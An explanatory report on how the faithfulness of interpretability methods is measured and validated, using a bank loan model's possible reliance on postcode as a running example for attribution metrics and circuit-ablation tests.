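# Metrics and technical standards for interpretability methods

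## What is an interpretability method, and what would it take to validate one?

An interpretability method is a procedure that produces an explanation of an AI model's behaviour. Some methods work from the model's inputs, some from its internal activity, and some from what it writes. Researchers also call the field explainable AI (XAI), and standards bodies mostly use the word "explainability". Developers use these methods to debug models and find patterns in data. Auditors would like to use the results as evidence, which is more demanding.

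Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether loan applicants will default, and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above a set level. Postcode often correlates with race and income, so an auditor wants to know whether the model relies on it. The bank replies that the model "does not use postcode" and offers an interpretability tool's output as proof. The auditor then asks how anyone checked the tool.

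The accuracy of an explanation can already matter legally. A US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and official guidance requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the duty to give reasons remains in force despite recent deregulation. The federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025, and a 2026 rule removed the test for discriminatory effects from the regulation that contains this duty.

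The bank's sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that postcode is not an input to the model, that changing the postcode would not change this applicant's score, that it would not change any applicant's score, or that the model does not work out location from other inputs. The last reading is the hardest to check. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested explanation tools on real US credit data and concluded that an input a tool marks as important partly stands in for other inputs that correlate with it. A low importance score for postcode might therefore mean only that another input carries the same information.

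### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes the common techniques. SHAP computes each input's contribution to a prediction. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a version for refusal notices that divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among groups of inputs. Each group's share is the average change in score when its values are switched from the reference applicant's to the refused applicant's, taken over every possible order of switching the groups. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case and takes the scores from the simple model. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to the actual case.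 With any of these techniques, the bank's evidence would be a score near zero for postcode.

Other methods produce claims about parts inside the model. The model is usually a neural network, whose internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the applicant's postcode, from those numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite the numbers as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People then label each feature according to what activates it. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that supposedly carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits largely by ablation, which means replacing a component's activity with zeros, an average or activity from another input, and seeing what changes in the output. The bank might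 report that a probe failed to recover postcode, or that switching off a "location" feature left decisions unchanged.

Those two reports differ in strength. A probe shows that information is present, but a network can carry information that it doesn't use in its decision. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since a better classifier might have found it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists claiming causation from probing alone among the field's common errors. The paper used several language models to rate up to 186 claims from interpretability papers. Depending on the rater, 34% to 51% of the claims were judged stronger than their methods supported. The raters agreed only moderately, so these figures are rough.

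Finally, some methods explain a model's output in words. A language model that screens applications can write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or justify the decision afterwards. Developers can also train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote. The bank could then show the auditor a paragraph about card balances and missed payments that never mentions an address. People can easily read and use such text without technical training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such explanations can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations that influenced the output.

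Research and practice favour different kinds of method. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with concepts (a category that includes SAEs), 19% with the mechanisms inside models, and 18% with feature attribution. Yet 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had used feature attribution, so an auditor today is most likely to meet a list of scores for a model's inputs.

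### Accuracy, plausibility, faithfulness and completeness

The accuracy of a model's decision is separate from the faithfulness of its explanation. When a model refuses a loan applicant, the decision is accurate if the applicant would have defaulted, and the explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the refusal. A faithful explanation of a bad decision is valuable because it lets a developer find the fault. A model can also predict defaults very well while the interpretability method gives false reasons for its predictions.

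Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader. A credit officer would accept "three missed payments" as an explanation even if the model had relied on postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need one. They give the same warning about tests of whether explanations help people do their jobs. A tool could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and their results would improve, even though the highlights did not reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous in an audit because nobody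 has a reason to look further.

Jacovi and Goldberg also urge researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it is wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this idea into a definition, under which an explanation is faithful relative to a stated set of interventions if, among other conditions, it predicts their effects within a stated tolerance. For the loan model, the claim might become "replacing the postcode with any other in the region moves the predicted default risk by less than half a percentage point", which an auditor can test.

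Completeness is the degree to which an explanation accounts for everything that produced the behaviour. Several different formulas share the name, and Moshkovitz and colleagues use it for whether an explanation covers enough for its intended purpose. Their example of an incomplete explanation is a heat map that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found but leaves out the risk factors and anything that bears on diagnosis. Completeness matters more in the bank's case than it may seem to. A US refusal notice gives up to four reasons, while a complex model may weigh hundreds of inputs. All four reasons can be true even if postcode was the fifth, so a list of true reasons cannot establish that the model "does not use postcode" unless the list leaves out nothing of consequence.

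### Metrics, benchmarks, standards and certificates

When the auditor asks how anyone checked the tool, the bank could give any of five answers, and vendors and researchers often fail to distinguish between them.

| | What it is | What it would be for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A rule that turns a model and an explanation into a number | The average change in predicted risk when the postcode changes |
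| Benchmark | A fixed set of models, cases and tasks for comparing tools | Several tools' scores on the same refused applicants |
| Validated metric | A metric with evidence that its number tracks faithfulness, and how closely | Results on models whose use of postcode is already known |
| Technical standard | An agreed document that sets requirements or a test procedure | A written test for claims that a model ignores an input |
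| Certificate | An independent body's statement that something meets stated requirements | A statement that the tool passed that test |

Blattner and Spiess's study shows how much metrics and a benchmark can establish on their own. They gave commercial and open-source tools the same 3,000 applicants, all with a predicted default risk above 10%, and had each tool identify the four inputs that drove each refusal. One metric looked for other applicants who closely matched on those four inputs and checked whether the model refused them too. Another shifted the four inputs in the applicant's favour and compared the drop in predicted risk with the drop from shifting randomly chosen inputs, or closely correlated ones. Some tools clearly beat these comparisons, while others did no better than random choice, which is useful for a bank to know before buying one. Because nobody knew the true drivers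 of the refusals, the study could rank the tools against one another and against chance, but could not establish that any tool had named the right inputs.

A standard or a certificate adds authority to a test but doesn't make it a good test. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is any need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. NIST's *Conformity assessment* lists testing, inspection and certification among its forms. Products are certified by a third party, according to a summary of the relevant ISO/IEC standard reprinted by the trade body ECIA. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest as a user. Even so, a certificate is only as informative as the requirement behind it. If the requirement were only that the tool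 "provides an explanation", the bank's tool could honestly pass without telling the auditor anything more about postcodes.

### What validation means

Measurement science has a fairly settled idea of what it takes to trust an instrument, and a thermometer illustrates most of it. (Certifiers use "validation" a little differently: in the ISO/IEC vocabulary it confirms the "plausibility" of a claim about an intended future use, which has nothing to do with how convincing an explanation sounds.)

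Construct validity is evidence that a score measures the property it is named after. The earliest thermometers, open to the air, also responded to atmospheric pressure, so the column could rise without the room getting warmer. A similar problem arises in interpretability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people might represent the profession or the sex, and testing on the same data cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, if nearly all the bank's low-income applicants live in two districts, a feature labelled "low income" could equally represent postcode.

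Before anyone can test construct validity, they have to decide what the score should measure. Shanklin and colleagues separate three levels at which two measures can disagree. People may hold different concepts of faithfulness, they may share the concept but specify it differently, or they may agree on the specification and differ only in how well they estimate it. Only the third is measurement error in the ordinary sense, and it is the only kind of disagreement that can be resolved by checking whether two measures converge. They argue that most disagreement among existing measures for input scores is about specification. One measure tests whether the decision depends on the named inputs, while another tests whether those inputs would suffice for it, and both are reasonable readings of the same explanation. The auditor and the bank would have to agree on which reading "does not use postcode"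 refers to before any test result could count as evidence.

Checking a thermometer also takes something whose temperature is already known. Laboratories buy certified reference materials for this kind of purpose. IAS (2022), an accreditation body, defines these as materials that come with documents, issued by an authoritative body, stating a property's value and its uncertainty. Explanations mostly have no equivalent. Seth and Sankarapu point out that researchers have no ground truth for why a real model did what it did, so they instead measure properties that a good explanation ought to have. The nearest substitute for a reference material is a model that someone built to use postcode or to ignore it.

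Repeatability means that an instrument gives the same reading twice under the same conditions, which AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* lists as the same procedure, operators, equipment and place, within a short time. Reproducibility, or agreement between laboratories, is a harder test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that rerunning the same software configuration establishes only repeatability. Reproducibility requires independent sites and implementations. It matters for SAEs because two laboratories that trained theirs on different data could examine the bank's model in good faith and report different features. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found using chat-formatted text, failed to generalise when the same model read ordinary web text.

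A diagnostic test is the better comparison for error rates. A doctor who orders one can look up how often it misses the disease and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool correctly clears 95% of the models that ignore postcode and wrongly clears 20% of those that use it. If half of all lenders' models use postcode, a model that the tool has cleared still has a 17% chance of using it (0.10 ÷ 0.575). If only a tenth do, the chance falls to about 2%. To calculate this chance, the auditor needs both error rates and some idea of how common the problem is.

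An instrument also comes with conditions of use, such as a temperature range or a group of patients. For interpretability tools, these have to be quite detailed, because a small difference in settings can determine whether a tool works. The tools that did best in Blattner and Spiess's tests all used SHAP and picked the inputs with the largest positive scores. Tools that ranked SHAP scores by absolute size did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Evidence that SHAP works in general would therefore not have shown the bank whether its own tool worked.

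Interpretability has many metrics and benchmarks but little of this groundwork. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of the papers they reviewed claimed to test faithfulness and 17% proposed new metrics, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. Of the people they surveyed, 44.1% said they had difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The field lacks metrics validated with reference cases and published error rates, and it lacks standards specific enough for a tool to fail. The bank can give the auditor a tool's score, and perhaps its leaderboard rank, but it cannot yet say how often a tool with that score is wrong.

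## How is faithfulness measured when an explanation ranks inputs?

Most tests of feature attribution scores change some inputs and measure how the output changes, since a high-scoring input should matter more than a low-scoring one. The test's designer chooses which inputs to change, what to replace them with and whether to retrain the model afterwards, and these choices can reverse the result.

Removing one input at a time can hide the importance of two inputs when either alone is enough to raise the output to its maximum, as *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) showed with a small network. Suppose part of the bank's model is a risk flag, f = min(1, x1 + x2), where x1 is 1 if the applicant's postcode lies in a certain district and x2 is 1 if the applicant's nearest branch does. Either input raises the flag to 1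 by itself, and the second adds nothing. The applicant has both, so the input is (1, 1) and f = 1. The baseline, a reference case that stands for the absence of the inputs, is (0, 0), where f = 0.

| Procedure | Calculation | Scores | Question it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one input | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 0, and the same for x2 | (0, 0) | Would the output change without this input? |
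| Insert one input | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 1, and the same for x2 | (1, 1) | Is this input enough by itself? |
| Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) | An input gains 1 if added first and 0 if added second | (½, ½) | What does the input add on average, over every order? |
| Integrated gradients | As both inputs rise together, f responds to each with slope 1 until halfway, then slope 0 | (½, ½) | How much of the rise accrues to this input along a straight path? |

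All four calculations are correct. The bank could truthfully report that postcode scored zero under deletion, and an auditor using insertion would find that postcode alone triggers the flag.

### Removing and restoring inputs

An image has thousands of pixels, so researchers usually remove them cumulatively. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined two metrics for this. For deletion, they rank the pixels by score, replace the highest-ranked ones with a constant value, record the probability that the model still gives its original class, and continue until nothing is left. For insertion, they start from a blurred image and restore pixels in the same order. Each metric is the area under the resulting curve:

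Deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x with its top fraction t removed) dt

Insertion = ∫₀¹ f(blurred x with its top fraction t restored) dt

A good explanation has a low deletion area and a high insertion area. Both metrics rely on the model treating an altered image as the same image with something missing. Petsiuk and colleagues saw that this could fail during insertion, because a classifier may label the restored pixels a balloon if they form an oval on a plain canvas. To reduce the problem, they started insertion from a blurred image. They did not blur for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

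Deletion and insertion also favour different explanations. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion begins near the original image while insertion begins far from it, and found that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion. The paper recommends deletion, on which its own attribution method scored best, while RISE did well on insertion. In the two-input example, the deletion curve runs 1, 1, 0 and the insertion curve 0, 1, 1 whichever input comes first, so both metrics score every ranking the same.

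For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They proposed two measures of whether a model relied on the passages an explanation selects. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class, and r the selected words:

Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

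An explanation does well if the model loses much of its confidence without the selected words (high comprehensiveness) and if those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction (low sufficiency). When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues compute each measure for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. Both measures rely on the same assumption as deletion, that a text with words cut out is still a fair input for the model.

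In the example, an explanation that includes only x1 gets a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the worst possible score for this model. Including both inputs raises comprehensiveness to 1.

DeYoung and colleagues' results also include a case where the more plausible explanations scored lower on faithfulness. They tested several ways of scoring words on a film-review classifier. Attention weights, the model's own internal weightings of words, agreed best with the words people had marked (0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores). LIME did better on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores). On another dataset LIME led on both, so the two do not always conflict. DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question and chose not to favor any one metric.

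### Retraining after removal

A model that has never seen a picture with half its pixels greyed out may fail on one because it looks unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the accuracy of a standard classifier of the time fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%. The pictures therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the first model's drop in accuracy came from their unfamiliar look.

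Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), takes the pixels that a method ranks highest in every training and test image and replaces them with the average colour. It then trains new models from scratch on the altered images:

ROAR drop at t = accuracy on the original data − accuracy after removing the top fraction t and retraining

A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. When they didn't retrain the model, accuracy fell fairly quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which put the informative inputs last, so that ranking seemed reasonably good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until they began removing the informative inputs.

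They then tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections, training five models for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) all did worse than random rankings. Two methods, one that squares many noisy estimates and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

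ROAR corrects one fault but introduces another, because the retrained model is different from the one under examination. If postcode and nearest branch always agree in the bank's data, a model retrained without postcode can use the branch instead, and accuracy will not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide an input's importance, and they remove inputs at several levels partly to catch when a whole redundant group disappears. That would show what information the data contain, but an auditor who wants to know what the bank's existing model did with an application needs to test that model.

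### Predicting the effect of a change

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the scores as a forecast. Φ is the list of scores and I is a change to the inputs, drawn at random from a distribution that the tester chooses. Multiplying each score by the change in its input and adding up gives a predicted change in output. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

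Infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity is better, and the result depends on the distribution of changes to the inputs. In the example, if the tester always removes both inputs together, the output drops by 1. Scores of (½, ½) predict this drop exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while scores of (0, 0) have an infidelity of 1. If the tester instead removes one input at a time, the output doesn't change, so (0, 0) has an infidelity of 0 and (½, ½) has an infidelity of ¼.

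Yeh and colleagues proved that, in general, the method with the least infidelity depends on how the inputs are changed. For tiny changes to single inputs, it is the gradient. Setting one input at a time to zero favours scores from one-at-a-time deletion, and a particular weighting of random subsets favours Shapley values. Changing all the inputs to their baseline values at once favours any method whose scores add up to the total change in output. A vendor free to choose the changes can therefore choose which method scores best, so the auditor has good reason to specify them first.

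The same paper measures sensitivity, the most an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is desirable, but a tool that gave every applicant the same explanation would get a perfect score. In most of their experiments, Yeh and colleagues lowered both sensitivity and infidelity by averaging explanations over nearby inputs.

### Scores that add up

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, distrusted tests of this kind. Every one they could think of mixed up three possible faults: the altered data might be unnatural, the model might be misbehaving, or the attribution method might be wrong. They instead listed properties that any good method should have and built integrated gradients to satisfy them. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

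IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The path from the baseline to the actual case is a straight line, and α is the fraction of it covered. The scores satisfy the completeness axiom:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This requires a sensible baseline and a function that is differentiable almost everywhere, as ordinary neural networks are. A black image is a natural baseline for photographs, but a loan application has no obvious equivalent, and using a different reference applicant changes both the total and how it is divided among the inputs.

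Completeness in this sense guarantees only that the scores add up to the right total, which is weaker than the completeness an auditor wants. In the example, (½, ½) adds up to 1, but so do (1, 0) and (5, −4). Two well-regarded methods can also divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the case of min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where integrated gradients assigns everything to x1, while Shapley values split it evenly. They concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

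The paper that introduced integrated gradients argued that it was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims. It singles out the method with other sets of axioms, though someone still has to choose which axioms to require.

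### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set a less demanding requirement, that an explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model learned. Saliency maps are feature attributions drawn as pictures, with the important pixels highlighted. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

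Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. Guided backpropagation and a method combining it with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network the researchers randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. People had found them convincing because they outlined the object in the photograph.

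Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the bird in the picture was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. When they kept the sign of each score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately. Whether the method passes therefore depends on whether the user looks at signs, a choice that also separated good tools from bad ones in Blattner and Spiess's credit study.

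Failing these checks rules a method out for debugging, but passing them is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Gradients passed but did worse than random rankings on ROAR, as did integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness by construction. The results also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the checks on composite images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed, so the checks no longer gave a reason to prefer one to the other. Researchers still use the original check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier.

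### Disagreement in practice

A data scientist who runs two attribution tools on one prediction may get two different answers. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists about what they count as a disagreement, and 84% said they met the problem in their day-to-day work. Based on the interviews, they developed quantitative measures of disagreement and used them to analyse how often explanations conflict. They also studied how practitioners resolve the conflicts, and called for principled evaluation metrics that would help practitioners tell a reliable explanation from an unreliable one.

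The two-input example shows why explanations can disagree, as they do in the study, even when every tool is working correctly. It also gives reason to doubt that agreement is a good goal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that attribution tools agree about it more. This might make the model easier to explain, but two tools can agree and both be wrong. Researchers have also shown that a model's developer can manipulate attribution explanations.

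### What a score cannot establish

The bank infers from a near-zero score that the model does not use postcode. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can be worthless. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete, in the adding-up sense, and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds together separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

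They frame the auditor's problem as a hypothesis test. The auditor sees a score and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near this applicant, such as "the output stays flat as the input changes" and "the output changes". Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting the second. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. The theorem states that

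Specificity ≤ 1 − Sensitivity

A coin toss achieves ½ and ½, so the score offers no guaranteed improvement on a coin toss.

The idea behind the proof can be seen in a model with one input, where completeness forces the score to equal f(x) − f(baseline). Suppose one model has f(x) = x(1 − x), another has f(x) = 0 everywhere, and both are explained at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. Both get a score of 0, although the first model's output is falling at x = 1 and the second's is flat. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any score and any local behaviour, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Such a model only has to bend somewhere between the baseline and the point being explained.

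Because worst cases might be rare, the researchers also looked at averages. For one very simple family of curves, the sign of the score gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and took 20 test cases from each. To find the true local behaviour, they moved one input up and down by a tenth of its range and recorded the output. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

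The theorem does not apply if the auditor knows that the model is linear, or has other information that narrows down the possible models. Gradients remain reliable for sufficiently small changes. The completeness identity still holds, so scores can divide up the difference between an applicant and a reference case. The theorem also formally assumes inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but their experiments left out categories such as postcode.

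The theorem also does not rule out direct testing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly. The bank could rescore the application with every other postcode in the region and report the largest change in predicted risk. This would show whether changing the postcode alone affects that applicant's predicted risk, without an attribution method. It would not show whether the model infers location from other inputs.

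### Whether agreement has improved

There is little sign that faithfulness metrics agree more than they did in 2022. Seth and Sankarapu wrote in 2025 that evaluation was still fragmented, with different studies using different metrics. They cite research showing that faithfulness scores change with the baseline and the order in which inputs are removed, and that the results of randomisation checks change with how researchers normalise and compare the attribution maps. Their position paper does not measure whether agreement has improved since 2022. Shanklin and colleagues argued in 2026 that most disagreement comes from different specifications of faithfulness. If they are right, better estimation alone would not produce agreement.

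*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being equally good models that rank the correlated inputs differently. For gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, the paper derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the scores of two inputs with correlation ρ. That is about 5 to 1 at a correlation of 0.9, although the paper adjusts the formula to fit its experiments. Its authors checked the proof by computer, so a logical error is unlikely, but the assumptions may not fit a given bank's model.

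Scoring correlated inputs as a group avoids some of this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for group attribution. In the two-input example, if the auditor treats postcode and nearest branch as a single "location" input, deletion, insertion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give it a score of 1. The auditor would still have to decide which of the model's inputs to group.

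## How is faithfulness measured when an explanation names parts inside the model?

Rescoring an application with other postcodes cannot show whether the bank's model infers location from the remaining inputs. Finding out requires looking inside the model. Suppose the bank looks and reports that a small circuit produces the refusals, and that nothing in the circuit represents location. Most tests of such a claim overwrite the activity of some components and measure how the output changes. They work much like the deletion tests for inputs, and their results depend just as heavily on the replacement the tester chooses.

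### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. For the loan model, it would go as follows:

1. Choose two applications that are alike except for location, so that the postcode, the nearest branch and anything else that gives away the address differ between them.
2. Run the model on both and record the activity of every component.
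3. Run the first application again, but overwrite one component's activity with the value recorded from the second.
4. Let the model finish its calculation, and compare the predicted risk with the risk from the original run.

If the risk moves towards the second applicant's, the component carries information about location and the model uses it. A probe could show only that the component carries the information.

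Researchers usually call the input that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered version "corrupted". Copying a component's activity from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the model needs that component for the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether the component is enough to restore it. The two tests can disagree when either of two components is enough on its own to produce the behaviour, as deletion and insertion did in the two-input example.

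Ablation uses the same overwriting step to remove a component's contribution. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe four kinds of replacement, including patching, which they call resample ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement activity | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything, including an average level that later components may rely on |
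| Noise | The activity that a noisy version of the input produces | Much of the input's information, though the result may be unlike anything the model normally meets |
| Mean | The component's average over a set of reference inputs | Whatever varies across the reference inputs |
| Resample | The component's activity on a different input | Whatever differs between the two inputs |

Mean and resample ablation both preserve what the reference inputs have in common. If every applicant in a bank's reference set lives in one district, the replacement values still reflect that district. The bank could then ablate a location feature and see no change in its decisions because the ablation removed almost nothing.

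### One circuit with two scores

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use what has become a common formula:

Faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of the intact model − score with everything ablated)

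The score is often a logit difference, which is the model's raw output for the right answer minus its raw output for a wrong one, before the model converts these outputs into probabilities. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the intact model, and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated one. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

Many researchers accept the smallest circuit that reaches a faithfulness score of about 0.8. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, which studies why models that take both speech and text tend to follow the text when the two conflict. They replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with activity from a counterfactual prompt. One model needed 20% of its components to exceed 0.8, and the other needed 10%.

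The ablation can determine whether a circuit passes. In this example, with invented numbers, the model and the circuit are the same in both columns:

| | Mean ablation | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Everything ablated | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Circuit alone | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness | (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80 | (1.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.40 |

Both calculations are correct. Under mean ablation, the circuit receives average activity from the rest of the model, while under resampling it receives activity from another input, which may favour the wrong answer. This circuit works with average activity but not with misleading activity, so the bank could truthfully report 0.80 and an auditor 0.40.

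### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while missing parts, so Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set three tests for circuits in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, works out who receives something in a sentence. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attributed this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. In their account, the heads find the names, discount the one that appears twice and output the one that remains.

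Let M be the intact model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. K is a set of the circuit's components, and v is a single component. The tests are:

Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small

Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

Minimality: |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| should be large for at least one K, whichever v the tester picks

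Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences that followed the same templates but contained three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. The intact model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance. That percentage is the circuit's score divided by the model's, without subtracting a fully ablated baseline. By the same calculation, the invented circuit above would get about 0.83 under mean ablation and 0.25 under resampling.

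The completeness test checks whether an explanation leaves out backup components. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task. An explanation that names only one of them still gets a perfect faithfulness score. But if the tester removes that sub-circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model can still do the task with the other sub-circuit. GPT-2 small has such backups. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally output the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

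Checking every possible K was impractical, since even 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole families of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched for the worst case by adding one component at a time and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score, so the circuit failed this hardest completeness test. In the minimality test, every component made a difference of at least 1% of the original score for some K, which meant the circuit contained little that was irrelevant.

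Faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse explanation, a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right name. This circuit came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did. Random knockouts showed that it was incomplete, although the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Wang and colleagues also left the model's MLP layers, which process each word position separately, untouched in all these tests. Ablating every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads do not fully explain how it does the task.

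Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, adding a sentence so that both names are repeated should confuse it. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the same name again, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This evidence is useful because it comes from the unaltered model, though the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

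Completeness is the most important test for the bank. A circuit based on missed payments and card balances could reproduce the refusals almost perfectly even if a separate part of the model used location to produce the same answers for most applicants.

### How much the method changes the score

Two years later, Miller and colleagues retested the GPT-2 circuit with small changes to the procedure. They counted six choices that a tester has to make:

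- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths
- what replacement values to use
- which word positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

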